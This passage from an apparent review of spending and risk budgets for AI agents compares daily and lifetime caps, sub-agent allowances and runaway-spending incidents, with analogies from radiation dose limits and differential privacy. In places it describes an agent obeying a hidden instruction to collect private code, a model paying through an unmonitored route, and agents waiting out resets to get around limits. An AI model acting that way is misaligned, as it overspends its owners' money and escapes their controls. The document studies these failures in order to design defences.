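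The spending total resets each day, but the ledger stores every payment, so a lifetime budget would need little more than adding up the whole ledger. The records described in the paper don't include who paid, so all the agents using the system share one budget. For the experiments, each request also specifies whether the spending rules apply, which a real agent should not be able to choose.

**Spending limits in a credential.** *AIP* (Prakash, 2026) proposes an Agent Identity Protocol, in which an agent carries a signed digital credential stating what it may do and how much it may spend. The agent can give a helper a narrower version. In tests, the software rejected every attempt to widen a credential's authority, including attempts to raise its budget.

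But the figure in the credential is only a ceiling. The software that checks the credential doesn't subtract past spending or amounts already given to helpers. Suppose a main agent with a ceiling of $5 gives ten helpers $1 each. All ten credentials are valid because each helper's ceiling is below $5, but together they allow $10. Prakash leaves the total to whatever system runs the agents. That system can't simply rely on the costs recorded in the credentials, because by default the agents report those costs themselves.

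*Concordat* (Sikaroudi, 2026) solves the problem of the ten helpers by subtracting each helper's allowance from its parent's budget, much like the conservation law in Ye and Tan's agent contracts. A helper can't have unlimited use of something that is limited for its parent.

An early version of the software accepted negative allowances, so an agent with $3,000 could have given a helper minus $500 and been left with $3,500. Sikaroudi fixed this bug in the next version, along with another that let agents continue after their dollar budget ran out. The published experiments tested whether agents asked customers for confirmation, so they provide no evidence of how well the budgets work.

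Docker's shared budget avoids double counting without dividing the money in advance. Suppose ten helpers have $3,000 between them, and one needs $500 while the others need $50 each. If each gets $300, the first helper runs out while most of the money sits unused. A shared budget covers all ten, but one faulty helper can spend it all. An owner could combine the two approaches by capping how much each helper may spend from the shared budget.

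In the token-bucket scheme of Parkinson and colleagues, sub-agents share one budget for access permissions, which is tied to their owner's credentials. Each minute that an agent holds extra permissions uses up some of the budget, and powerful or sensitive permissions use it up faster. When the budget runs out, the agent loses all its extra permissions at once.

Parkinson and colleagues simulated an attack in which an agent followed a hidden instruction to collect its owner's private code. The agent's budget held at most 600 units and gained five a minute. Each minute, the agent requested access to one private repository (a store of code). It got access to eight, had too little budget left for a ninth, and lost access to all eight about 18 minutes after it started. A separate rule stopped it from publishing the code. The budget couldn't have done that reliably, because a leak takes only seconds.

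This design has the persistent identity that a lifetime budget needs, but its bucket refills, so an agent could use up to 216,600 units over 30 days without any help from the owner. Setting the refill rate to zero would turn the bucket into a lifetime budget. Parkinson and colleagues also acknowledge that one compromised agent can use up a shared budget and block the others' work.

All of these designs count only what passes through them. An agent that finds another way to pay, as Opus 5 did in Meng and colleagues' experiment, can spend without affecting the ledger.

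### Whether to stop an agent at the limit

*We're going to need default hard budget caps on pretty much everything* (Willison, 2026) argues that services that charge by use should cut customers off at a set amount unless the customer chooses otherwise. Agents make it easy for inexperienced people to start services that cost money, and a rogue program could spend thousands of dollars before a sleeping customer reads an emailed warning.

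The usual objection is that a business doesn't want its website to fail because of a budget setting. Willison replies that most businesses would prefer errors to an unexpected bill of more than $10,000, and that the rest could tick a box to remove the cap. This argument is persuasive for personal projects and experiments, but weaker for a hospital or an online shop, where an hour of errors might do more harm than the bill. However, those customers are also the most likely to read the settings.

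Microsoft objects that monthly caps act too late. An agent may get a poor result and retry several hundred times, although no single call looks wrong, and Microsoft argues that a monthly total reveals the problem only after the run has finished. That is true of a bill, but OpenAI and Anthropic can refuse requests during the month. However, a monthly cap has to be large enough for a month's work. If the laboratory allows $3,000 a month for all its agents, one faulty run on the first day can spend everything, and the other agents have to stop for the rest of the month. A separate cap on each run prevents this.

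Microsoft's TokenOps also tries to correct a run before halting it. When a run has used about 80% of its budget, TokenOps switches it to a cheaper model and tells the model to answer with the information it already has. If the next response might exceed the remaining budget, TokenOps shortens it. At the limit, TokenOps refuses all further calls until a person restarts the run.

In Microsoft's tests, the average cost per run fell from $0.068 to $0.014, and the number of runs that finished within the cap rose from 18 to 26 out of 27. The baseline had no controls, so the tests don't show how much the gentler steps added to a simple cutoff. Microsoft also points out that a cost control doesn't check whether an answer is right. An agent that finishes early on a cheaper model may save money by doing worse work.

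Stopping partway can waste what the agent has already spent, or do harm. The laboratory's agent might buy an instrument and then be unable to pay for the adapter it needs. Providers reduce this risk in different ways. OpenAI lets a task in ChatGPT finish slightly over a user's monthly limit. AWS warns customers at 50%, 75% and 90% of their limit, and won't let them set a limit below $20 or its estimate of their likely spending, whichever is greater. AWS says the minimum makes accidental stops less likely, but a customer who wants a lower limit on a busy project must first shut down some of the project's resources.

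Setting aside each task's full expected cost before it starts prevents most half-finished work. If a task costs more than expected, the agent can draw on a small reserve, which it may use only to finish or cancel what it has started. The lifetime limit still holds if the reserve counts towards the $3,000.

A faulty agent that has hit a monthly cap can start again on the first of the next month without anyone having looked at it. A lifetime budget prevents this, because an agent that exhausts it stays stopped until a person decides to add money. The drawback is that an agent doing useful work also has to wait for that decision.

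## Case reports: fast and slow overruns

Some deployed agents have run without any effective limit and wasted a lot of money. Reports of these cases show how quickly the agents spent it, and the speed affects which cap would have helped.

### A catalogue of overruns

*Token Budgets* (Khan, 2026) catalogues 63 confirmed cases from 2023 to 2026 in which agents spent more than their owners intended. The cases come from GitHub, a site where programmers publish software and report faults in it. Khan chose 21 projects for building or running agents, each with at least 1,000 stars (a rough measure of popularity). Each project either offered a budget setting or had a fault report about runaway spending. Khan then searched the projects' fault reports for terms such as "budget", "infinite loop" and "runaway".

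The search produced 167 candidates, and Khan kept 110. A report qualified if it gave a figure for the loss or extra usage, if it described how the failure happened, or if the project's maintainers acknowledged the wider problem. The 110 reports consist of the 63 confirmed overruns and 47 supplementary reports. In 28 of the supplementary reports, maintainers accepted that a budget control was missing or broken. Another 14 are requests for such a control, and five are borderline.

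Retry loops, in which an agent keeps repeating a step that fails, are the most common mechanism, with 27 of the 110 rows. Poor visibility of costs accounts for 22 and delegation to sub-agents for 11. These counts include the supplementary rows, so they aren't counts of confirmed overruns.

A second person classified the rows independently. The two raters agreed closely on whether a row was a fixed bug, an unfixed bug, a maintainer's comment or a feature request (Cohen's kappa of 0.84, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). They agreed much less on the mechanism (0.44). Agreement was higher on which rows involved poor cost visibility (0.78), so that count is more reliable than the count of retry loops. The figure of 63 is also less certain than the 0.84 implies, because Khan separated confirmed overruns from the rest in a further step that the raters' labels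 don't reproduce.

Khan warns that the catalogue shows that overspending recurs but doesn't show what share of agents overspend, because Khan looked for projects where overspending had already come up. As a partial check, Khan also took 20 popular agent projects without searching for budget problems first, and found likely cases in 12 of them. Only one person classified those, and a project with thousands of users counts even if only one of them had the problem.

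Most of the documented losses are modest. In the largest, one user lost about $2,150. In a slower case, a user of the programming agent Claude Code spent $235 in four days because of a loop in how the agent condensed its conversation history. That averages about $59 a day, so a limit of $100 a day would never have stopped it if the spending was even.

### Three sub-agents and one budget

Khan also tested how sub-agents can overspend a shared budget. A program started three sub-agents at the same moment, all using Claude Haiku 4.5 and drawing on a budget of 0.06 cents. Each sub-agent made one model call that cost 0.023 cents, so the budget covered two calls but not three.

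In the unlocked version, all three checked the balance before any of them had recorded its cost, and they overspent in all 30 trials. Peng and Wu described the same failure with their team's credits.

The locked version let only one sub-agent use the counter at a time, and each had to reserve 0.031 cents before its call. It never overspent in 30 trials, but only one sub-agent per trial could make its call, because two reservations came to 0.062 cents, which was over the budget. The reservations were cautious estimates, and a second call would have fitted within the budget.

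Khan's own tool instead uses the programming language Rust, whose compiler checks a program before it runs and rejects it if two sub-agents hold the same budget. The programmer therefore has to divide the budget among the sub-agents beforehand. With a total of 0.06 cents, each share was less than the estimated cost, so no sub-agent ran. With 0.1 cents, all three ran and stayed within the total. A lock protects the budget just as well, but a programmer can forget to add one.

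The 30-to-0 result is weaker evidence than it looks. Khan turned off the model's randomness, so the 30 trials were nearly identical. The unlocked counter also overspends only when three calls together cost more than the budget, and at 0.1 cents the same code would have stayed within it. The test shows that the fault exists and that a lock fixes it, but not how often it occurs in deployed agents.

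In a separate test, Khan put an agent into a retry loop with a 2-cent spending limit and tried five existing controls. With each control, spending passed the limit in all 30 runs. Three of the controls limit the number of steps or turns but not the cost of each one. The other two add up the cost but check it only after each call. Khan's tool, which reserves the money before each call, stayed within the limit every time.

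### Three incidents and where they come from

The best-known slow overrun is a conversation between two agents that reportedly lasted eleven days and cost $47,000. ZenML's *Production Deployment Challenges and Infrastructure Gaps for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2025) summarises the account given by GetOnStack, the company that ran the agents. Four agents were helping users research market data. One asked another for help, the other asked for clarification in return, and neither had a rule for ending the exchange.

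Later versions come from the same account. *The Agent That Spent $47K on Itself*, by Anhaia, traces the story to a Medium post that the news site Tech Startups picked up in November 2025. Ye and Tan open their paper on agent contracts with the story and cite only the Tech Startups article. None of these retellings adds an invoice or a log. ZenML points out that GetOnStack was also promoting a product meant to prevent such failures.

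The weekly costs in the account also don't add up to $47,000. They are $127, $891, $6,240 and $18,400, a total of $25,658, which leaves more than $21,000 unexplained. An expensive loop is plausible, given how many Khan found, but the $47,000 figure and any daily average based on it are doubtful.

The fast case has a better source, *AI risk and resilience* (Mandiant, 2026), which Google's security firm based on its own field observations. *One runaway AI agent racked up a $50,000 cloud bill* (Pogorelec, 2026) brought the case to a wider audience, and *One null value, 15,000 API calls, a $50,000 bill* (Churchill, 2026) relays the details. A financial company had assigned an agent to resolve anomalies in its accounts. When the agent's formatting tool failed on a corrupted entry, the agent repeatedly tried to force a correction, making more than 15,000 paid calls in under an hour. This cost about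 $50,000 and disrupted live transactions. No attacker was involved. The company is unnamed, so outsiders can't check the case.

The third incident is much smaller. In *This CEO was out to dinner when he caught his AI agent*, Lichtenberg (2026) interviewed Branden Jenkins, the head of the software company Maxio. Jenkins had set up a prepaid wallet for his agent that charged his card another $1,000 whenever the balance ran out. At dinner, he saw on his phone that a weekend of programming had cost $1,000. Many of his staff have limits and need approval to exceed them, but Jenkins had no limit.

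This story changed within days. In Churchill's *The token wallet that refilled itself* (2026), the agent uses up one refill after another with nobody watching. But in the interview, Jenkins said he was directing the agent from his phone, and he blamed some of the waste on his own habit of chatting and asking for more. The original case therefore involved careless supervision as much as a runaway agent.

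### What each cap would have done

The table applies a limit of $5,000 a day and a lifetime budget of $5,000 to these incidents and to the Claude Code user in Khan's catalogue. It assumes that each agent spent at a steady rate and had used none of its lifetime budget before the incident began.

| Case | Reported cost | $5,000 a day | $5,000 lifetime budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting agent | about $50,000 in under an hour | stops it within six minutes | stops it within six minutes |
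| Two-agent loop | $47,000 in 11 days | never triggers | stops it on the second day |
| Refilling wallet | $1,000 in a weekend | never triggers | stops it after five such weekends |
| Claude Code user | $235 in four days | never triggers | stops it after about 12 weeks |

**The accounting agent.** Either the daily limit or the lifetime budget would have prevented about 90% of the loss if the software had counted each call as it happened. A cap checked against an hourly bill would have stopped the agent too late. If nobody had repaired the corrupted entry, the lifetime budget would have kept the agent stopped, but the daily limit would have let it spend another $5,000 each day, reaching $50,000 on the tenth day.

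At that pace, the agent could still make about 1,500 calls in six minutes, enough to disrupt many transactions. Churchill argues that the agent should have stopped when its tool failed and should have been able only to propose changes to the accounts. These controls address damage that a spending cap doesn't measure.

**The two-agent loop** spent $47,000 over eleven days, an average of about $4,300 a day, which is under the $5,000 daily limit. Because costs were rising, some of the later days may have exceeded the limit, which would then have paused the agents until midnight. But the limit would still have allowed up to $55,000 over the eleven days, more than the reported loss.

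The lifetime budget works well even if the weekly figures are the correct ones. Assuming even spending within each week, the agents would have reached the $5,000 limit on the fifth day of their third week in service. Stopping them there would have saved about $20,700 of the $25,658.

A tighter daily limit would also have worked. In the first week the agents cost about $18 a day, so an owner might have set a limit of $50, and the eleven-day loop could then have cost at most $550. But spending had already risen to about $127 a day in the second week. If that rise came from new users, a $50 limit would have turned some of them away. Similarly, the $5,000 lifetime budget would run out after 39 weeks at the first week's rate, and the service would then stop even if nothing had gone wrong.

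Anhaia suggests a cap on each conversation, for example $50. At $4,300 a day, the looping agents would have reached it in about 17 minutes, and other users' conversations could have continued. This works if the loop stays within one conversation, but agents that can open a new one get another $50.

Because the wallet refilled automatically, its prepaid balance no longer worked as a cumulative budget. Each refill renewed the balance without review, and with no minimum time between refills, the wallet didn't limit the rate of spending either. If Jenkins's agent had spent as fast as the accounting agent, the wallet would have charged his card every 72 seconds.

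Allowing one refill a month would have turned the wallet into a rate limit. Asking Jenkins to approve each refill would have been closer to what his staff already had, though someone enjoying the work may approve the next $1,000 without much thought.

### What case reports miss

These three incidents involved errors and loose supervision. No agent saved up an allowance or delayed a purchase to get around a limit, but none had an effective cap, so they had no reason to wait. The incidents therefore aren't evidence of whether, or how often, patient agents would use such tactics.

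Slow overruns are probably under-reported. A bill of $50,000 in an hour gets attention, while $60 of waste a day can look like an ordinary running cost. A case enters Khan's catalogue only if someone notices it, connects it with a particular piece of software and writes about it in public. Khan covers only English-language projects with public fault reports, which leaves out closed commercial products. We therefore can't decide which cap matters more by comparing the number of fast and slow cases in the catalogue.

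Some evidence suggests that gradual overspending is common. Lichtenberg cites a WitnessAI survey in which 68% of US companies said at least some of their AI projects had gone over budget in the past year. Uber reportedly used up its entire 2026 budget for AI programming tools within four months. These figures cover whole companies and include useful work that cost more than planned, so they don't measure how much agents waste.

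Case reports also provide little information about the harm caused by caps. When a lifetime budget stops a useful agent, the owner may lose a day's work but has no shocking bill to write about. A catalogue of overruns would leave that case out, however often it happened. To measure the harm, researchers would need records from many agents under known limits, including the runs in which nothing went wrong.

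## Other fields: radiation dose and privacy loss

With radiation and with data privacy, small harms can add up, and people have tried limiting them per period and in total. Employers have measured the radiation doses of hundreds of thousands of nuclear workers, and researchers have followed those workers for decades, whether or not they became ill. Data privacy offers a different kind of evidence, because mathematicians can prove limits on how much a series of published statistics reveals about one person.

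### Annual and career limits on radiation

The sievert measures radiation dose, adjusted for how harmful each type of radiation is. ICRPaedia's *Dose limits* gives the limits that the International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) recommends for workers: an average of 20 millisieverts (mSv) a year over defined five-year periods, and no more than 50 mSv in any single year.

The total for each period is therefore 100 mSv. Fixed periods allow the same kind of burst as a daily cap that resets at midnight. A worker could receive 50 mSv in each of the last two years of one period and the first two years of the next, for a total of 200 mSv in four years.

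These limits guard against two kinds of harm, injury and cancer. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) explains that some injuries occur only above a threshold dose, so keeping doses below the threshold prevents them. For cancer, current US rules use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that risk rises in proportion to dose, with no threshold. If this model is right, the annual limit reduces cancer risk only by slowing the growth of the total dose.

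The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) derived its annual dose limit for workers from a lifetime total. According to the Health Physics Society, the commission considered several possible doses over a working lifetime, judged about 1,000 mSv to be tolerable and converted this to 20 mSv a year, which implies a 50-year career.

NASA requires an astronaut's total career dose from spaceflight to stay below 600 mSv, regardless of age or sex (NASA, 2023). NASA set this limit by estimating the cancer risk for a 35-year-old woman, the most susceptible case in its model, and converting it to a dose (AIHA, 2021). The earlier standard capped the risk itself at a 3% chance of dying from a cancer caused by the exposure (quoted in National Academies, *Space Radiation and Astronaut Health*, 2021).

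Sky at Night Magazine's *New radiation limits for astronauts could make spaceflight fairer* equates 600 mSv to almost four years on the International Space Station. That is roughly 150 mSv a year, three times the ICRP's single-year maximum for a worker on the ground. The career limit allows long missions but ends an astronaut's time in space once it is reached. It offers little protection against a sudden large dose, and NASA has a separate requirement for bursts of particles from the Sun.

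An older US guideline combined the two approaches. Windows to the Universe's *Radiation Dose Limits (mSv) for the Rest of Us* lists an annual limit of 50 mSv and a lifetime guideline of 10 mSv times the worker's age. Someone who started work at 20 began with 200 mSv available and gained another 10 each year, like a token bucket with no maximum. A worker who received 50 mSv a year would reach the lifetime guideline after five years and could then receive only 10 a year.

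### Whether a slow dose does less harm

If the body repaired most of the damage between small doses, the harm from radiation would depend more on the rate of exposure than on the total dose. An annual limit would then be enough, and a career limit would force people out of their jobs for little benefit. Much of what we know about radiation and cancer comes from survivors of the atomic bombs dropped on Japan in 1945, who received their doses almost all at once. The International Nuclear Workers Study (INWORKS) follows workers in France, the UK and the US who received theirs over years.

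In *Risk of cancer associated with low-dose radiation exposure*, Leuraud, Richardson and colleagues (2021) compared the two groups after making them as similar as possible. For example, they kept only people exposed as adults and weighted the results for survivors to match the mostly male workforce. They measured dose in grays, a unit of energy absorbed per kilogram. For the workers' radiation, a dose has about the same value in grays as in sieverts. A milligray (mGy) is a thousandth of a gray.

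| | Bomb survivors | Nuclear workers |
|---|---|---|
| People | 45,625 | 259,350 |
| Average dose to the colon | 116 mGy | 19 mGy |
| Deaths from solid cancers | 7,982 | 16,279 |
| Of these, deaths the model attributes to radiation | 321 | 124 |
| Increase in solid-cancer death rate per gray (90% interval) | 28% (18% to 38%) | 29% (7% to 53%) |
| Increase in leukaemia death rate per gray (90% interval) | 275% (173% to 421%) | 315% (112% to 572%) |

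The estimates for solid cancer are almost identical, which suggests that spreading out a dose does not make it safer. But the interval for the workers is too wide to rule out that a slow dose does half as much harm as a fast one, which would mean an increase of about 14% per gray for them.

A later analysis makes it less likely that slow exposure halves the harm. Richardson, Leuraud and colleagues (2023), in *Cancer mortality after low dose exposure to ionising radiation in workers*, extended the follow-up by at least ten years in each country, covering 309,932 workers and 28,089 deaths from solid cancers. The death rate from these cancers rose by 52% per gray, with a 90% interval from 27% to 77%. Even the bottom of that range is nearly twice the 14% we would expect if slow exposure halved the harm. However, the researchers matched the workers to the survivors less closely this time.

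The association was also positive when the analysis included only total doses below 100 mGy. The estimated increase in risk in that range was 112% per gray, so the risk may rise more steeply at low doses than the full data suggest.

These estimates depend on detecting a small effect. At 52% per gray, the average worker's dose of about 20 mGy raises the risk of dying from a solid cancer by only about 1%. A slight difference in smoking between workers with high and low doses could produce an effect of that size, and INWORKS has no smoking records for individuals. Richardson and colleagues checked for smoking's influence indirectly. When they left out lung cancer, the estimate fell only slightly, to 46% per gray. They also found little association between dose and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which smoking causes but low doses of radiation are not known to cause.

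**Missing doses.** The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission's *INWORKS* points out that the study omits radiation from material that workers inhaled or swallowed, so it may overestimate the risk from the doses it counts. Workers with internal contamination do not seem to account for the result, since the estimate was higher, at 82% per gray, among the 84% of workers with no flag for internal contamination or monitoring.

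The variation between groups of workers is harder to explain. The estimate was 20% per gray for people hired before 1958 and 122% for those hired later. Better dose measurements may explain some of this difference, but a sixfold gap makes any single figure uncertain.

Results from other studies of workers also differ. Richardson and colleagues note that the risk per gray at Mayak, a Soviet plutonium complex, was three to four times lower than in INWORKS, though doses in Mayak's early years are very uncertain. An earlier study of 407,391 workers in 15 countries found a larger risk for all cancers, but *Radiation-related occupational cancer and its recognition criteria in South Korea* reports that this result was no longer statistically significant without the Canadian data, which had unreliable dose measurements.

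For leukaemia, the match in the table partly reflects survivors with very high doses. Below 500 mGy, Leuraud and colleagues estimated an increase of 59% per gray for survivors and 346% for workers, with wide intervals for both. The timing of a dose may also matter, but a running total counts a dose from 30 years ago the same as one from last year. *Updated findings on temporal variation in radiation-effects on cancer mortality* cites earlier INWORKS results in which the risk of one type of leukaemia varied with the time since exposure.

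On balance, the evidence supports counting the total dose. The remaining uncertainty affects the size of a career limit more than the case for having one. If slow exposure turned out to be half as harmful, regulators could double the limit and accept the same risk.

### A proposal to loosen the US rules

US rules currently require employers to keep doses under the limits and also "as low as reasonably achievable", a principle known as ALARA. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing this principle with specific precautions that become stricter as doses approach the limits.

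The proposal keeps the ordinary limit of 50 mSv a year for workers but lets them exceed it under a planned extension. The extension would allow up to 100 mSv in a single year and 250 mSv over five years, according to ASNT's *NRC Moves to Replace ALARA in Radiation Protection Overhaul*. The rule could take effect in early 2027. The table compares the main limits and leaves out other special exceptions. For the ICRP's limits, the last two columns assume that the five years match one of its defined five-year periods and the 30 years match six of them.

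| Rule | Most in one year | Most in five years | Most in 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICRP recommendation | 50 mSv | 100 mSv | 600 mSv |
| US ordinary limit | 50 mSv | 250 mSv | 1,500 mSv |
| US proposal, with extension | 100 mSv | 250 mSv | 1,500 mSv |
| NASA career limit | 600 mSv | 600 mSv | 600 mSv |

The extension doubles the possible burst without raising the five-year total. If cancer risk depends only on the total, this change matters less than the loss of ALARA, since most workers receive far less than the limits allow. McDermott (2026), in *As Trump boosts nuclear power, regulators seek to eliminate a longstanding radiation safety rule*, raises the possibility that doses will gradually rise. The NRC replies that the limits are well below levels associated with health effects and that ALARA is ambiguous. The first claim is more convincing for one year than for a career, because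 a worker who received the full 50 mSv every year would reach 100 mSv in two years, and Richardson and colleagues found an association with cancer below that total.

The scientific basis of the change is also in dispute. AIP reports that the Union of Concerned Scientists, an advocacy group, sees no technical basis for it. The American Nuclear Society's *NRC holds public meeting for proposed rule eliminating ALARA* notes that the proposal drops ALARA but keeps the linear no-threshold model on which ALARA is based. Pappas (2026), in *How could loosened radiation exposure rules affect public health?*, explains that the science is hard to settle partly because, at doses of a few millisieverts, researchers struggle to separate cancers caused by radiation from all the others.

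### How privacy losses add up

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much a published result can reveal about any one person. *Privacy Odometers and Filters* (Rogers, Roth and colleagues, 2016) defines it by comparing two databases that differ in one person's entry. In the simplest version, a release has a privacy loss of at most ε if no result is more than e^ε times as likely with one database as with the other. A release with zero loss reveals nothing about the person. At a loss of 1, a result can be up to 2.7 times as likely, and at a loss of 16, almost 9 million times as likely.

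Software can limit privacy loss by adding randomness. Suppose a phone reports whether its owner takes a certain medicine, sending the true answer 73% of the time and the false one 27% of the time. The privacy loss is the natural logarithm of 73/27, which is about 1, and the owner can plausibly deny whatever the phone reported.

If the phone answers the same question every day with fresh randomness, the privacy losses add up, reaching a total of 31 after 31 days. Anyone who can link the reports and takes the majority answer will be right more than 99% of the time, even though each report is deniable on its own.

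### Apple's daily allowance

In 2016 Apple began using differential privacy to collect data from users' devices, such as which emoji people type. It did not publish how much privacy loss it allowed. Tang, Korolova and colleagues worked this out by examining the software's code, changing its settings and watching what it sent (*Privacy Loss in Apple's Implementation of Differential Privacy on MacOS 10.12*, 2017).

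Each piece of data had a loss of 1 or 2, which is in line with academic practice. But the software allowed several reports a day:

| Type of data | Loss per report | Reports added to the allowance each day | Loss allowed per day |
|---|---|---|---|
| New words | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Links into apps | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Search hints | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Emoji | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | | | **16** |

The allowance renewed every day and had no lifetime limit, so the permitted loss reached 5,840 after a year. In practice the daily loss was lower on Macs, at 6, because the collection of app links did not yet seem to work there.

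Unused allowance also rolled over. In one of Tang and colleagues' examples, a user types no emoji for 20 days, then types two in each of ten languages. The next time the software sends reports, it sends ten, and it sends ten more the day after. The laboratory's $100 daily cap doesn't let unused allowance roll over. Apple's design let the total grow without limit and also allowed a burst after a quiet spell.

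Apple protected the balance in some ways, and Tang and colleagues couldn't speed up its renewal by changing the computer's clock. But anyone with administrator access could raise the balance by editing a database, and twice in six months it jumped for reasons the researchers couldn't identify. Apple could also change the daily rate without telling users. In a test version of the next iPhone software, the permitted daily privacy loss had risen by at least 29.

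The sum of the losses is an upper bound, and Apple may have been able to learn much less. Apple said it attached no user or device identifiers to the reports, so it might not have been able to link one person's reports together. Tang and colleagues left the question of how much this protects users to future work. They asked Apple to publish its settings, let users adjust them, and set meaningful limits on daily and lifetime loss.

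### For and against renewing a privacy budget

If the privacy budget doesn't renew, a company has to stop collecting data or make each report much noisier. Suppose a phone has a lifetime privacy-loss limit of 16 for emoji data. It can send 16 reports with a loss of 1 each, and then it must stop. To send 1,600 reports, it would have to cut the loss to 0.01 per report, and the company would need roughly 8,500 times as many reports for the same precision.

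Renewal is easier to justify when each new allowance covers only new information. For example, a web browser that helps advertisers count which advertisements led to sales might allow a privacy loss of 1 each week about that week's browsing. The privacy loss for anything a person did in only one week would then never exceed 1, no matter how long the browser kept reporting.

A weekly privacy budget protects what someone did last Tuesday much better than it protects a lasting fact about them. If an illness affects someone's browsing every week, a weekly limit of 1 allows a possible privacy loss of 52 over a year. If ten advertisers each had their own allowance and pooled their results, the figure would be 520.

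### When each request depends on earlier answers

Simple addition often overstates the total loss. Random errors partly cancel, so a result known as advanced composition gives a tighter limit for many small releases. For k releases with a loss of ε each, the total is at most

ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1)

except with a small probability δ. For 10,000 releases with a loss of 0.01 each, addition gives 100. The formula gives about 6.3 if we accept a one-in-a-million chance of exceeding it.

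The formula assumes that the number of releases and the loss of each one are fixed beforehand. Real analysts look at one answer before deciding what to ask next. Rogers and colleagues give the example of an analyst who keeps asking questions until an answer passes some threshold. Nobody knows in advance how many questions that will take, so nobody can state the total loss in advance. They show that waiting until the analyst finishes and putting the actual number of questions into the formula can give an invalid limit.

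They propose two tools that remain valid when the analyst chooses everything along the way:

- **A privacy filter** starts with a fixed budget. After each round it either lets the analyst continue or cuts off access, and it guarantees, except with a small chosen probability, that access ends before the loss exceeds the budget.
- **A privacy odometer** has no budget. It shows a running upper limit on the loss so far, and with high probability the limit is correct at every round.

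A filter is a lifetime budget for privacy loss, and an odometer keeps a running total without a cap. Both work if the software simply adds up the losses. *DDUO* (2021), which describes software for tracking privacy loss while a program runs, notes that in this case choosing the losses along the way, rather than in advance, adds nothing to the total.

Rogers and colleagues' filter achieves nearly the same limit as the tighter formula, advanced composition, with somewhat worse constants. An odometer's limit must sometimes be looser than that, because it has to hold at every moment, including one an analyst picks because the loss is unusually high. For a database of n people, their odometer's limit is looser by a factor of at most about √(log log n). This is roughly 1.6 for a million people, ignoring constants, so the difference is small.

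### What carries over to agents

An owner can copy the ICRP's method of choosing a tolerable total and dividing it by the expected length of the work. This works for radiation because careers end. An agent may keep running past the expected end, so the owner also needs to enforce either the end date or the total.

The running total also has to follow whatever carries the harm. Workers who change employers keep the dose they have already received, so a career limit needs records from every job, just as an agent's lifetime budget needs a ledger that survives restarts. Dividing one dangerous job among ten workers can keep each of them under the limit, but if cancer risk is proportional to dose, the expected number of cancers stays the same. Giving each copy of an agent its own budget creates the same problem.

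Unlike radiation, however, an AI agent could plan around its limit by waiting for a reset or looking for a route that nobody monitors. INWORKS can show whether harm accumulates when exposure is slow, but not what happens when the source of the harm can adapt in these ways.

Privacy research is a closer guide here. Rogers and colleagues' proofs hold even against an adversary who sees every earlier answer before choosing the next request. A spending ledger that adds up purchases and checks the total before each one is equally robust, because no order of purchases can exceed the $3,000 limit. A lifetime risk budget that adds up probabilities is robust too. But a safety limit that assumes a fixed number of actions is not robust if the agent can decide when to stop.

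Like a spending cap, a filter covers only what passes through it, so it can't protect data that the analyst can also get elsewhere.

The biggest difference is that dollars are a much poorer guide to harm than dose or ε. Dose predicts cancer reasonably well across a large group of workers, and ε limits what anyone can infer from a release, but an agent can do more damage with a $5 purchase than with a $500 one. Nobody has measured an equivalent of the 52% per gray for agents. The laboratory's owner therefore knows from a $3,000 budget how much money is at risk, but still has to judge separately what the agent could do with that money.
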